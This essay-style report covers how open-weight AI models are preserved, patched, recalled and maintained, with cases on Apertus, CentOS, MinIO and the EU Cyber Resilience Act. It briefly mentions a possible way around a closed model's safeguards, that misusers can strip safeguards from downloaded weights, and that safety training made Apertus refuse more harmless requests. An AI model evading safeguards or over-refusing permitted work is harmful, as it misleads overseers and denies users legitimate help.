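On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig traces the order to a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in finding software flaws. The department ended the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

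Customers lost the models for more than two weeks because the only company running them obeyed the order. If the same order had covered an open-weight model, the developer could have removed the model's page, and American hubs and hosts could have stopped offering it. A clinic with a copy on its own server could have kept using it as before. This might have been illegal, because a government can forbid use of a model even if it can't reach the copies. Hospitals and large companies would probably obey such a ban, but criminals would not.

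Chinese open weights are the most likely target of restrictions in the United States. They account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, and in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*). By the end of that month, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had signed a letter defending open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). Anthropic had not signed, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He favored safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

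Sanctions could affect users differently depending on the model's license. The Entity List mainly restricts what companies may supply to the firms on it, so its effect on someone who only downloads a free file is uncertain. A ban on dealing with Moonshot would more clearly affect K3's larger hosts, because they need an agreement with Moonshot and could no longer lawfully get one. Hosts of GLM-5.2 need no agreement with Z.ai, so a similar ban on Z.ai would affect them less.

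China may also restrict AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on October 16 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for new open-source exports. Checkpoints that Chinese developers have already published would stay outside the controls. The next checkpoint might need a license, and the government could then block its release even if the developer had sincerely promised it.

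### Archives, escrow agents and private copies

A developer that has promised to keep its weights available for decades can hand that job to an archive. *Managing Research Data in Big Science* (2012) describes the standard arrangement. The developer and the archive agree on what the archive will receive, including the information people will need to interpret the files. Once the archive accepts the files, it takes on the duty to preserve them and must have an explicit plan for doing so. An ordinary upload to a hub does not transfer that duty.

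Physicists already do this with smaller models. *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses* (2023) calls Zenodo, an archive run by the European physics laboratory CERN, the natural home for trained models too big for the field's own database, but warns that size may become an obstacle. Zenodo's standard limit has been 50 gigabytes a record, so K3 would need 32 records. The archive would have to preserve more than the weights. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) says AI preservation has to consider things such as training data, infrastructure and software like PyTorch. The case of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a good reason to include even the smallest settings files.

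An escrow agent is a third party that holds something and hands it over when an agreed event occurs. Software customers have long used escrow to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. For weights that are already public, escrow adds little beyond a clean reference copy. Escrow could be more useful for unpublished material, such as training code that outsiders would need to fix the model after the developer closed.

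Escrow could also have strengthened the promises to release weights later. For Grok 3, xAI could have deposited the weights with an agent in August 2025, with instructions to publish them the following February. The instructions would have needed an exception for serious safety findings, with someone other than xAI deciding whether it applied. They would also have needed to bar xAI from taking the weights back, because otherwise the arrangement would have had the weakness Schelling saw in his house buyer's bet.

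Some developers promise to preserve weights without giving outsiders access to them. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Without such preservation, historians and researchers have only a closed model's outputs after it is retired. An essay on vale.rocks complains that nobody will be able to inspect early AI systems as people can inspect early computers. Outsiders also cannot easily check that Anthropic is keeping its commitment.

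Anyone can check a promise of public access by trying to download the files. Keeping the weights privately would still be a useful fallback for open-weight developers. A developer that had to take down a download page for legal or safety reasons could keep the original weights and leave their signed checksums online, so that a hospital still running the model could at least find out whether its copy was genuine.

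## What a safety patch for released weights can do

A signed checksum can show a hospital that its copy of a checkpoint is genuine, but the copy still has every fault it had at release. The developer can change the weights or the system around them to stop the clinic model's dangerous dosing advice, but either patch protects only the people who install it.

### Five kinds of patch

The most thorough fix is a new checkpoint. The developer trains the model further on examples of the right behavior, such as asking for a child's weight before suggesting a dose, and publishes the full set of new weights. Because this training changes numbers throughout the model, it can also damage unrelated behavior. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes several such side effects in version 1.5 of Apertus, a family of Swiss open models. One late stage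 of training improved most of the models' image skills but lowered their accuracy at locating described objects in pictures by about 17 points. The safety-related stages also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Unlike version 1.0, version 1.5 sometimes names another company as its maker.

Developers therefore have to test a new checkpoint for much more than the fault it is meant to fix. The Apertus team ran about 65 automated checks on every release candidate. When a behavior got worse, the team compared checkpoints from each training stage on the same prompts to find where the problem began. Users who dislike a new checkpoint can go back to the old files.

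A developer can instead publish a small add-on set of weights, which users load together with the unchanged model and can remove by loading the model without it. The usual kind is a LoRA adapter, which adds a small correction inside the model's layers. It is much quicker to download than a new checkpoint, but it fits only models with the same internal structure. It needs the same tests, because a small correction can still have wide effects.

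The developer can also change the prompt template, the fixed text and formatting that software puts around each user's message. A new template might tell the model never to suggest a dose without the patient's weight. The developer can also correct faulty settings published with the model. Before the release of Apertus 1.5, the company OnPrem.ai found that the larger model sometimes requested information from an outside program and then made up the reply, because a faulty setting let it keep writing when it should have stopped and waited. The team corrected the setting. Template changes are easy to make, but they need testing in long conversations and in other languages, where a model may stop following its instructions. They have no effect on products that use their own template, and anyone can undo them in a text editor.

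An external filter is a separate program, often a second AI model, that checks requests before the main model receives them or answers before the user sees them. The clinic company's filter might compare each dose in a draft note with a drug database. To test it, the company has to count false alarms as well as misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 notes contain a dangerous dose, and the filter catches 18 of them but also stops 5% of the safe notes. Doctors then get 49 false alarms and 18 real ones, and may start to ignore the alarms. Tse and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can switch such filters off, but still recommend them because they prevent accidents and give other companies a starting point for their own safeguards.

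The fault may also be in the serving software, the program that loads the weights and handles requests. The hosting company Infomaniak wrote code for running Apertus 1.5 on images and sound. Xu and colleagues found that when this code processed several files together, it changed the numbers that represented each file to the model. The code now processes files one at a time. Developers test such a fix by checking that the same input gives the same result as before, whether it is processed alone or in a batch. A fix may slow the software down or break another model that depends on the old behavior. Users can stay on the old version, but most companies already have a routine for updating software, while few have one for updating model weights.

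### An experiment with a very small patch

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested an add-on far smaller than a LoRA adapter. A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. The patch consists of 50 extra lists, which the software inserts before the user's text. These lists don't stand for real words. Training adjusts their numbers to push the model toward safer answers, without changing the model's own weights.

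In Llama-2-7B, one of the patched models, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the whole patch has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% as many as the model. At two bytes per number, the patch takes up 0.4 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model.

The method requires a safer model for the patched model to imitate. In the first stage of training, the patched model learns to reproduce the safer model's answers. In the second, it is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the safer model and one from the original, and learns to favor the safer model's. The researchers threw out pairs in which the two answers were about equally safe or even the safer model's answer was unsafe. Used alone, the first stage produced fluent text but only modest safety gains, while the second made the model safer but its writing worse.

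They tested patches for three problems:

- **Toxic language.** They patched models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya 23 families and generated 25 answers to each prompt in a held-out set designed to provoke abuse. An automatic scoring service rated the answers. The patch lowered toxicity substantially, while a plain instruction to "Generate safe responses" barely helped.
- **Gender bias.** On 144 prompts about people at work, the patched models came close to models that other researchers' methods had retrained to remove bias.
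- **Harmful requests.** They trained patches that made Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 models refuse more of these.

Overall, the patches improved safety about as much as LoRA adapters with roughly 200 times as many parameters, which is a good result for a file small enough to email. However, the main models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and toxic language is much easier to score automatically than a subtly wrong dose. The method also helps little with a fault that every available model shares, because there is then no safer model to copy.

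An outsider could make such a patch, because the method needs only the safer model's answers, not its weights. This supports the view that users of open weights can manage on their own if the developer stops helping. They would still have to check the safer model's license, since some licenses restrict training on a model's outputs. They would also need software that accepts raw numbers as input, and many hosted services do not.

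### How a fix reaches derivative models

Suppose the second firm in the clinic example sold its model to a hospital, which compressed it to fit on its server. When the developer publishes a corrected checkpoint, the models held by the clinic company, the second firm and the hospital do not change.

To pass the fix on, the clinic company has to fine-tune the corrected checkpoint on its notes again and repeat its tests. The second firm can then do the same with the clinic company's new model, and the hospital can compress and test the result. The fix goes no further if any of them has lost its training notes, gone out of business, or decided that the work isn't worth it. If each of the three passes a fix on 60% of the time (an invented figure), the hospital's patients benefit from only about 22% of the developer's fixes (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

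The clinic company could try subtracting the old checkpoint's weights from those of the corrected one and adding the difference to its own model. This takes minutes and needs no training data, but it may fail if the company's fine-tuning changed the same weights as the fix. The company would have to test the result as carefully as it would a new model.

Even a derivative model built on the corrected checkpoint may not be safe, because fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that standard tests often miss this. Compressing a model can also damage it. Outside testers of Apertus 1.5 found that storing its numbers in 8 bits did almost no harm, but that a 4-bit format used in one part of the smaller model made it produce invalid output. A developer that has tested a patch only on the uncompressed model cannot promise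 that it works on the compressed copies many people run.

Filters and serving software avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on the exact weights. A filter that checks doses in written notes works with any model that writes notes, so the hospital could install it without waiting for the clinic company or the second firm. A fix to the serving software helps every model that runs on it. For an urgent fault, a developer should publish a filter at once and a new checkpoint later.

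The developer also has to find the people who need the fix. Model hubs show which models were derived from which, but rely largely on what uploaders declare. Tse and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights, and watermarks that identify altered copies. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat both with some effort. But they could still help developers warn firms that merely forgot to label their models, since those firms aren't trying to hide anything.

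### How many people a patch leaves exposed

The share of use that a patch leaves unprotected is

**remaining exposure = 1 − Σ sᵢaᵢ**

where sᵢ is group i's share of all use of the model, and aᵢ is the proportion of that group's use that has moved to the patched version. The figures in this table are invented.

| Group | Share of use | Rate of adoption | Share × adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of hosting companies | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
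| Companies running the official checkpoint | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Users of derivative models | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| People who never update | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 65.5% |

The patch leaves 34.5% of use exposed. Persuading the last hosting companies to install it would lower that to 32%. Raising adoption among users of derivative models from 15% to 60% would lower it to 25.5%, so a developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on helping those users install the patch.

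The formula assumes the patch always works. If it prevents the bad advice only 90% of the time, exposure rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.655, or about 41%. The formula also treats all use as equally dangerous. That is reasonable for bad dosing advice, which nobody wants, but badly misleading for a model that can help build weapons, because the people most likely to misuse that ability will keep the old version. They can also remove safeguards the developer built into the weights.

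Nobody has good figures for how quickly users of open weights adopt patches. Download counts give a rough idea of how long old checkpoints stay in demand. The page for Swiss AI's *Apertus 8B Instruct 2509*, a checkpoint from September 2025, showed 116,417 downloads in one month before version 1.5 came out in 2026. Automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, so there were probably far fewer users. Hack Apertus' *Build on Apertus* lists the 2025 checkpoint alongside version 1.5 for a series of programming events that runs until May 2027, so new projects may still start on the older model.

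Stable Diffusion 1.5 lasted longer. Software still depended on it when Runway deleted it in August 2024, although Stability AI had released version 2.0 in November 2022. But many users move to new models quickly. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Neither software dependencies nor download counts show how many old copies are still running, because a hospital that downloaded a model once may use it for years without downloading it again.

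### Apertus and its missing output filter

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre develop Apertus under the name Swiss AI. They publish its training data and code as well as its weights, and have made unusually specific statements about updates.

One of these concerned personal data. A person may ask a developer to delete information about them, but the developer cannot simply find and erase a name in a model's weights. For version 1.0, Swiss AI planned to handle such requests with an output filter. *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes the use policy, which said that Swiss AI would "regularly provide a file with hash values". A hash value is a short code computed from a piece of text. The user's software would compute the codes for names and phone numbers in the model's answers and delete any that matched the file, so the file would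 not have to list the names themselves. But a misspelled name would produce a different code and get through.

Swiss AI strongly advised users to download and apply an output filter every six months. But in late July 2026, more than ten months after the release, the page for *Apertus 70B 2509* still read "Currently no output filter is provided." Swiss AI gave no reason there, but it may have received no deletion requests that called for a filter.

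Version 1.5 has no filter either. According to the page for *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI now plans to handle deletion requests by filtering its training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to download the new weights every six months. This is much more work for users than a filter would have been. The larger model's weights take up 132 gigabytes, and a company that has fine-tuned them would have to repeat that work and its tests twice a year. It is also more work for Swiss AI, which released its first two versions about a year apart.

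New weights may not remove the data completely. Swiss AI made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further, so filtering the later training data would not directly delete anything version 1.0 had already learned. The developers use a training method that limits word-for-word memorization, which reduces the problem.

Swiss AI has done more to make sure it can reach its users. To download version 1.5 from Hugging Face, people must log in, share their username and email address, and accept the Apache 2.0 license and an acceptable use policy. Xu and colleagues explain that this gate records users' agreement and gives the developers a list of people to contact about updates.

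The list covers only people who downloaded the model from Swiss AI. jondale offers a compressed copy of the 2025 checkpoint as *Apertus 8B Instruct 2509 GGUF*, and Swiss AI has no automatic record of who downloads it. A participant in the forum discussion argued that people who receive a redistributed copy under Apache 2.0 have to follow only that license, not the use policy. If so, the advice to update does not legally apply to them either.

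Swiss AI keeps its license, use policy and privacy policy in a public repository where users can see what changed and when. The repository also holds a summary of the training data and a document on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Xu and colleagues note that neither document is presented as satisfying any legal obligation. The use policy quoted in the forum makes users responsible under data protection law for personal data they process with the model, and requires them to cover the universities' losses if a third party sues over their use. Users of version 1.0 therefore carried a legal risk that the filter should have reduced.

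A safety patch does not oblige anyone to update. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), public bodies and companies already use the first version of Apertus, including in the Canton of Ticino. They may keep using it for as long as they like.

### License clauses that require or allow updates

Some developers have tried to require users to update their models. Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) let people use and share a model but ban listed harmful uses. The one for Stable Diffusion 1.5 also required users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version of the model.

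It is hard to say what that clause required. Runway published version 1.5, while Stability AI separately trained and published version 2.0, so a user could argue that 2.0 was a different model. A company whose product worked only with 1.5 could argue that switching was more than a reasonable effort. Many people stayed on version 1.5 for years. The clause would have been clearer if it had required users to correct specific faults within a set time.

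In its RAIL license for the Micro-World release, *Micro-World [Open RAIL-MSD]*, AMD reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the license, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. The license does not require users to use the latest version. A user who breaks the license can lose it and must then delete the model. However, people who license a derivative model to others apparently have to pass on only the list of banned uses, so the right to update might not cover the derivatives that most need it.

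Google's terms for its Gemma models before Gemma 4 also let it restrict use remotely. Google could easily do this where it hosted the model itself. It had no obvious way to do so on a clinic's own server, because downloaded weights can run without a connection to Google. A clause can make a remote restriction lawful, but someone still has to build the software to enforce it, and users would have to install that software and leave it running.

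### A proposed right to recall a model

*On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) contains the most developed proposal. It would let a developer require everyone to move to a newer version, add new restrictions on use, or end the license. The developer would announce these rights at release by putting an "M", for "Modifiable", in front of the license's name, as in "M-Apache 2.0".

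Gagnon and colleagues start from the fact that some dangers appear only after release. A model may leak its training data or turn out to have hidden behavior, and people may find harmful uses that its makers never imagined. New laws may also make developers liable for models they can no longer control. Under an ordinary open license, the developer can do nothing about copies already in use. Gagnon and colleagues cite WizardLM-2, which Microsoft released under Apache 2.0 and then deleted. People who already had the model could keep using and sharing it. They call it defeatist to believe that a release cannot be undone.

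The proposal's example is a model that analyzes how people move in order to prevent accidents at work. Its developer learns that others are using it for mass surveillance by recognizing the way people walk, and that its assessments of which workers need a break are unfair to women. The developer could ban that kind of analysis, offer a corrected tool, or revoke the license if the dangers were serious enough. Users would have 30 days to comply.

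The proposal has several safeguards against abuse. A developer would have to apply any change to all similar users and act in good faith to prevent harm or legal liability. It could not use these powers to start charging for the model or to shut out a competitor. New restrictions would have to be clear enough for users to know whether they were complying, which would rule out bans on "evil" uses. The license for JSON, a data format, has such a ban, requiring that people use the software "for Good, not Evil" (*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, 2020).

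The proposal's weakest point is enforcement. Everyone who redistributes the model would have to include the notice, and Gagnon and colleagues accept that license files alone probably wouldn't get it to every user. If no copyright covers the weights, the developer could enforce the notice only against people who had agreed to its terms. Some people also ignore licenses. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their license prohibited this.

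A recall would therefore work mainly on people who obey licenses. Many of them would stop using a dangerous model after a warning alone, because they don't want to harm their customers or face lawsuits. The legal right to recall a model adds most when a company would obey a license but ignore a warning, such as a host that keeps selling access to a faulty checkpoint because it is popular. There may be quite a few such companies, and some have many users, so the right could still prevent real harm.

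Forced updates could also make users less safe. If the developer can change a model on a hospital's server, so can anyone who breaks into the developer's systems. Even a genuine update can introduce new faults, as Apertus 1.5 did, and a hospital should test software before letting it rewrite patients' notes. Xu and colleagues count a fixed and documented model as one of the benefits of open weights for regulated sectors. A license that only required users to install the update themselves would avoid the break-in risk, but 30 days might not be enough. If the clinic company, the second firm and the hospital each needed 30 days in turn, the hospital would finish on day 90. Gagnon and colleagues say, though, that the period should depend on how difficult the change is.

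The developer could also abuse these powers. "Good faith" is hard to disprove, and avoiding liability counts as a good reason under the proposal. A developer that wanted to retire a free model could probably find some legal risk to cite. A small company that doubted the stated reason would have to stop using the model or go to court, and it might lose its customers long before a judge ruled. The risk of abuse is greater if a competitor buys the developer. Users who expect abuse may avoid even safe M-licensed models.

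A developer cannot fully promise both that users may keep a checkpoint forever and that it can recall the checkpoint. It could come closer to offering both by making the permission irrevocable but giving users a narrow duty to fix serious faults. If an independent body confirmed a specific danger, users would have to stop running the model in the affected way until their copy passed a published test. They could pass with the developer's new checkpoint, someone else's patch or a filter of their own. This would stop hospitals that follow the license from using a model that gives dangerous advice, without letting the developer decide which model they use, but it would not stop people who ignore the license.

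### Fixing problems before release

Because patches miss the users most likely to cause deliberate harm, developers of dangerous models have good reason to act before they publish the weights. They can, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist attempts to restore the dangerous ability far better than models given safeguards after training. The filtering didn't make them worse at unrelated tasks. The Apertus team likewise removed personal information and toxic text from its training data.

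Tse and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know which texts give a model which abilities. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt. Developers can filter out only the dangers they think of, so nobody would have known to remove whatever caused the bad dosing advice.

Outside testing before release can catch faults of that kind. One month before Apertus 1.5 came out, 15 organizations with about 50 engineers and experts tried the weights, and separate groups tested their safety. They found problems that the developers' own tests had missed, although some serving software still mishandled the model's requests to outside programs at launch. While the developers could still change every copy, OnPrem.ai found the setting that led the larger model to invent replies. People who downloaded the released model therefore got the corrected setting and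 didn't have to install a patch.

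## Promises to keep supplying fixes

Testing before release doesn't catch every fault, so people who run a released model also depend on someone to keep fixing it. Fixing a model, unlike hosting it, takes staff, chips for retraining and testing, and people who remember why they built the model as they did.

Open licenses do not oblige anyone to supply fixes. MIT and Apache 2.0 provide the files "as is", without any warranty. MinIO, a storage software company, tells users that its open license, the AGPL, "provides no obligation by any party to support, maintain, or warranty" the program.

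A supplier that promises maintenance usually states a support period. That period ends on the end-of-life date, after which the supplier issues no more fixes, even though the software still runs. The supplier may also publish a security contact, an address where people can report flaws. A contact is more useful if the supplier also says how soon it will answer.

### CentOS Linux 8 and its missing seven years

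CentOS Linux was a free operating system that the CentOS project built from the published source code of Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), which Red Hat sells with support. According to endoflife.date, each major CentOS version except version 8 got security fixes for as long as the matching RHEL release did.

The CentOS project released version 8 in September 2019 and published an end-of-life date of May 2029. On December 8, 2020, Bowen announced in *CentOS Project shifts focus to CentOS Stream* (2020) that version 8 would end at the close of 2021. Users who had planned on almost ten years of fixes got about 27 months. CentOS 7 kept its original end date of June 2024, so users who had upgraded promptly lost fixes sooner than those who had stayed on version 7.

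On the CentOS mailing list (2020), Matthew Phelps called the change a breach of trust and perhaps of contract. Bowen replied that the page with the date "was never a contract". He was probably right about the law, since users had paid nothing and the project had only put a date on a web page. Users had reasonably inferred, from the specific date and the record of earlier versions, that the project would treat the date as an obligation. But Red Hat had taken over the project in 2014 and could change its priorities.

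Even the new date caused a dispute. Someone filed a complaint in CentOS's issue tracker that updates had stopped six weeks before it.

CentOS refused to lend hardware, staff or its name to anyone who wanted to continue the rebuild, but said it would not stop people from using the code. Others took over quickly. The Rocky Linux project supports its own rebuild, Rocky Linux 8, until May 2029, according to the Rocky Linux Forum's *What is EOL of RL8*. Help Net Security's *CloudLinux provides extended lifecycle support for CentOS 8 until late 2025* reported that the company CloudLinux offered updates through 2025 for users who wanted to stay on CentOS 8.

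Red Hat was still writing fixes for RHEL 8, so these groups mostly just had to rebuild them, but this made them dependent on Red Hat's source code. In 2020 CentOS had assured users that "Nothing will change about how the source code is published". In June 2023 Red Hat stopped publishing the RHEL code in its old location, which left CentOS Stream, a version that runs slightly ahead of RHEL, as the only public source.

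### MinIO stops building, then stops fixing

In October 2025 MinIO, which makes software for storing very large collections of files, stopped supplying ready-made copies of its free edition, so users who wanted a security fix had to compile the source code themselves. LowEndBox (2025) quotes the company as saying the project was receiving bug fixes and security patches "for now".

That lasted about two months. On December 3 MinIO put the free edition into maintenance mode, in which it would consider critical security fixes case by case. In February 2026 it declared the code "no longer maintained" and closed the repository to changes. It's FOSS's *MinIO Is Done With Open Source, What Are Your Options?* (2026) reports that the repository briefly reopened before MinIO closed it again on April 25. MinIO now directs users to AIStor, its commercial product, which has a free edition with its own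 license.

MinIO had promised much less than CentOS. It offered support "on a best-effort basis" and gave no end-of-life date. Users inferred from years of free builds that more would follow, and MinIO gave them some encouragement by recommending compiling from source to get the latest security updates. That advice is still on the project's page, below the notice that the company no longer maintains the code.

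Ruohang Feng, the founder of the database project Pigsty, started a fork of MinIO that became SILO. Feng restored the ready-made builds and an administration screen that MinIO had removed. SILO's report on the first year lists 604 code changes between MinIO's last public release and October 26, 2026. These changes fixed seven publicly listed flaws disclosed after that release. The worst, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let anyone who held one shared secret pose as an administrator.

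This is the fork's account of its own work, but it identifies each flaw and the code that fixed it, so outsiders can check. It also lists storage problems that the developers tried to solve but had to leave unsolved. Automated scanners often report MinIO flaws in SILO that its developers have already fixed, because the code keeps MinIO's internal name. A hospital running a patched derivative model could similarly have trouble proving that it had the fix.

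### A support period required by law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes some maintenance a legal duty. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. Whoever sells such a product under their own name is the manufacturer and must handle the product's vulnerabilities throughout a support period.

The support period must be at least five years, or the product's expected time in use if that is shorter, according to the text quoted in *Support period*. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* adds that products likely to last longer should have longer support, and that the manufacturer must state at the time of sale the month and year when support ends. Each security update must stay available for ten years after its release or until the support period ends, whichever is later. At the storage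 price assumed earlier, keeping one corrected checkpoint of a model as large as Kimi K3 for ten years would cost about $3,700, excluding downloads.

An AI developer might argue for a shorter support period on the grounds that people use a model for only a year or two. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that the European Commission, in its official guidance, considers what users expect and what the product is for. A hospital system would therefore probably need longer support than a novelty app. The Act also lets a manufacturer fix only the latest version of its software if users can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for adjusting their systems. It is unclear whether repeating months of fine-tuning would count as such a cost.

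Most of this is not yet in force.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| September 11, 2026 | Duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | Most other duties, including the support period |

The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) points out. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability must send a warning within 24 hours and more details within 72. Its final report is due 14 days after a fix is available.

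The Act is about security, which is narrower than safety. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A flaw that lets an attacker extract patients' notes from the clinic software would qualify. Bad dosing advice given to an honest doctor probably would not, so a manufacturer could meet its duties under the Act without fixing that fault.

The Act allows fines on manufacturers of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the first section's invented example of five years of patches, if a fine raised D, the loss from enforcement, from $5 million to $16 million, the chance of enforcement needed to keep the developer patching would fall from 80% to 25%.

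Free software often falls under lighter rules. An open-source steward is a foundation, company or other organization that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but doesn't put it on the market itself. The European Commission lists a steward's main duties as keeping a cybersecurity policy, cooperating with authorities and reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. How much a steward has to report depends on how involved it is in development. It does not have to supply fixes for five years, and authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act.

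Stewards' reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act began in September 2026, and their other duties start in December 2027, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) that the Commission did not say whether occasional help is enough to make an organization a steward.

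### Which models the Act would cover

The European Commission published its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on July 27, 2026. The guidance is not binding, and the Commission may address the Act's overlap with the AI Act later, so applying the guidance to models takes some inference. The table relies mainly on the reasoning in the March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026).

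| What someone supplies | Probable position |
|---|---|
| A file of weights alone | Uncertain, because the Act defines software as computer code |
| A free model with code, under MIT or Apache 2.0 | Outside the manufacturer's duties if not monetized; the developer may be a steward |
| A free model under a restrictive license | No open-source exemption; covered if it counts as software and the supply is commercial |
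| A paid edition of an open model, for customers to install | Covered, with the seller as manufacturer |
| A model inside a program that customers install | Covered, with the program's seller as manufacturer |
| A model that customers reach only through a website | Generally not covered |

The Commission describes computer code as instructions, written either in a programming language or in the form a processor runs. Weights are numbers that a separate program reads, so a file of weights looks more like data. But developers nearly always publish weights with code for running them, and a regulator could treat the package as one product. The Commission already treats a printer and its separately downloaded driver as one product.

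A developer that releases a model for free can avoid the manufacturer's duties most easily if the model counts as free and open-source software. To qualify, the license must let people freely use, modify and share the software, and the source code must be public. Meta's Muse Model License would probably fail because it bans some uses. Kimi K3's license might also fail because larger hosts need Moonshot's agreement. A developer that restricts its license may therefore take on more duties to its users. Even a model under Apache 2.0 could fail if "source code" for a model means the training code, which few developers publish.

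A free program can count as a commercial product if its developer makes money from related services. The Commission gives the example of a free VPN program that lets people pay for extra servers. But when a company sells one edition of a program and gives away a nearly identical one, the Commission treats the free edition as not on the market. A model that runs well without the developer's paid service seems closer to the second case. Selling optional support separately does not change that result, but reserving guaranteed security fixes for paying users does.

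Asking users for personal data can also make a release commercial, unless the data is used only for security, compatibility or interoperability. Swiss AI collects email addresses for Apertus 1.5 partly to record that users accepted its terms. If a company collected data for that purpose, its release might count as commercial, but Swiss AI's universities could probably rely on a separate exemption for nonprofit organizations.

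The clinic company's position is simpler if it sells a program that clinics install. It is then the manufacturer and must check the model in its program as it would any other component. It must also report vulnerabilities in the model to whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written. It cannot pass its five-year duty to a developer that gave the model away. If the program counts as a medical device, EU medical device law applies instead.

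### What open-weight developers offer

The licenses of the leading 2026 releases, including Google's Gemma 4, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, specify no support period. Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer use Apache 2.0. Under GLM-5.3's license, a large host can owe Z.ai a security review without being entitled to fixes in return.

Swiss AI's plan to release new Apertus weights twice a year goes further. But the plan is meant to remove personal data, so Swiss AI could keep to the schedule without ever correcting faulty medical advice.

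Developers are more willing to provide contact details than to commit to a response time. In 2025, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's model pages listed email addresses for questions. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 had separate channels for reporting security bugs, risky outputs and license violations, which helps reports reach the right team. None of the three developers promised in these documents to answer within a set time.

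Companies can buy firmer promises for the software around a model. In 2025, the NVIDIA AI Enterprise subscription offered nine months of security fixes for standard production versions and three years for long-term ones. A hospital could plan around those dates, but the fixes cover only software flaws. If it also wants someone to correct the model's answers, it should get that commitment in the contract, along with the checkpoint and the kinds of fault covered.

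Apache 2.0 lets anyone charge for support or a warranty, as long as they take on the obligation themselves and do not bind the developer. So an outside firm could promise the clinic company five years of fixes for Gemma 4 without asking Google.

### Whether an outsider could keep the promise

Such a firm would have the weights, but usually not the training data, the original safety tests or the people who made the model. SILO's developers also lacked MinIO's staff, but they had all the source code.

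| Task | SILO, with full source code | A firm with only a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a reported fault | Run the program | Run the model |
| Find the cause | Read the code | Often guess, since the cause may be in the training data |
| Make a fix | Rewrite the faulty lines | Fine-tune the model or add a filter |
| Check for side effects | Run existing tests and write more | Write new tests and compare with the old checkpoint |

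Suppose the model suggests dangerous doses because a textbook in its training data had misprinted tables. The developer could find the tables, correct them and retrain. The outside firm could only train the existing model further to give better answers, and might miss a drug nobody had complained about. A dose-checking filter would be safer because it would not depend on knowing the cause.

Missing safety tests are easier to replace. The firm can put its own questions to both the old and the patched model to see what the patch changed, but it needs many questions. If the patched model answers 300 dosing questions without a dangerous mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1%, since a model that bad would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. At that rate, 100,000 notes would include about 1,000 dangerous ones. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about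 3,000 questions, all answered without a dangerous mistake. At two minutes an answer, a pharmacist would need 100 hours to check them, and would have to repeat the work after every patch.

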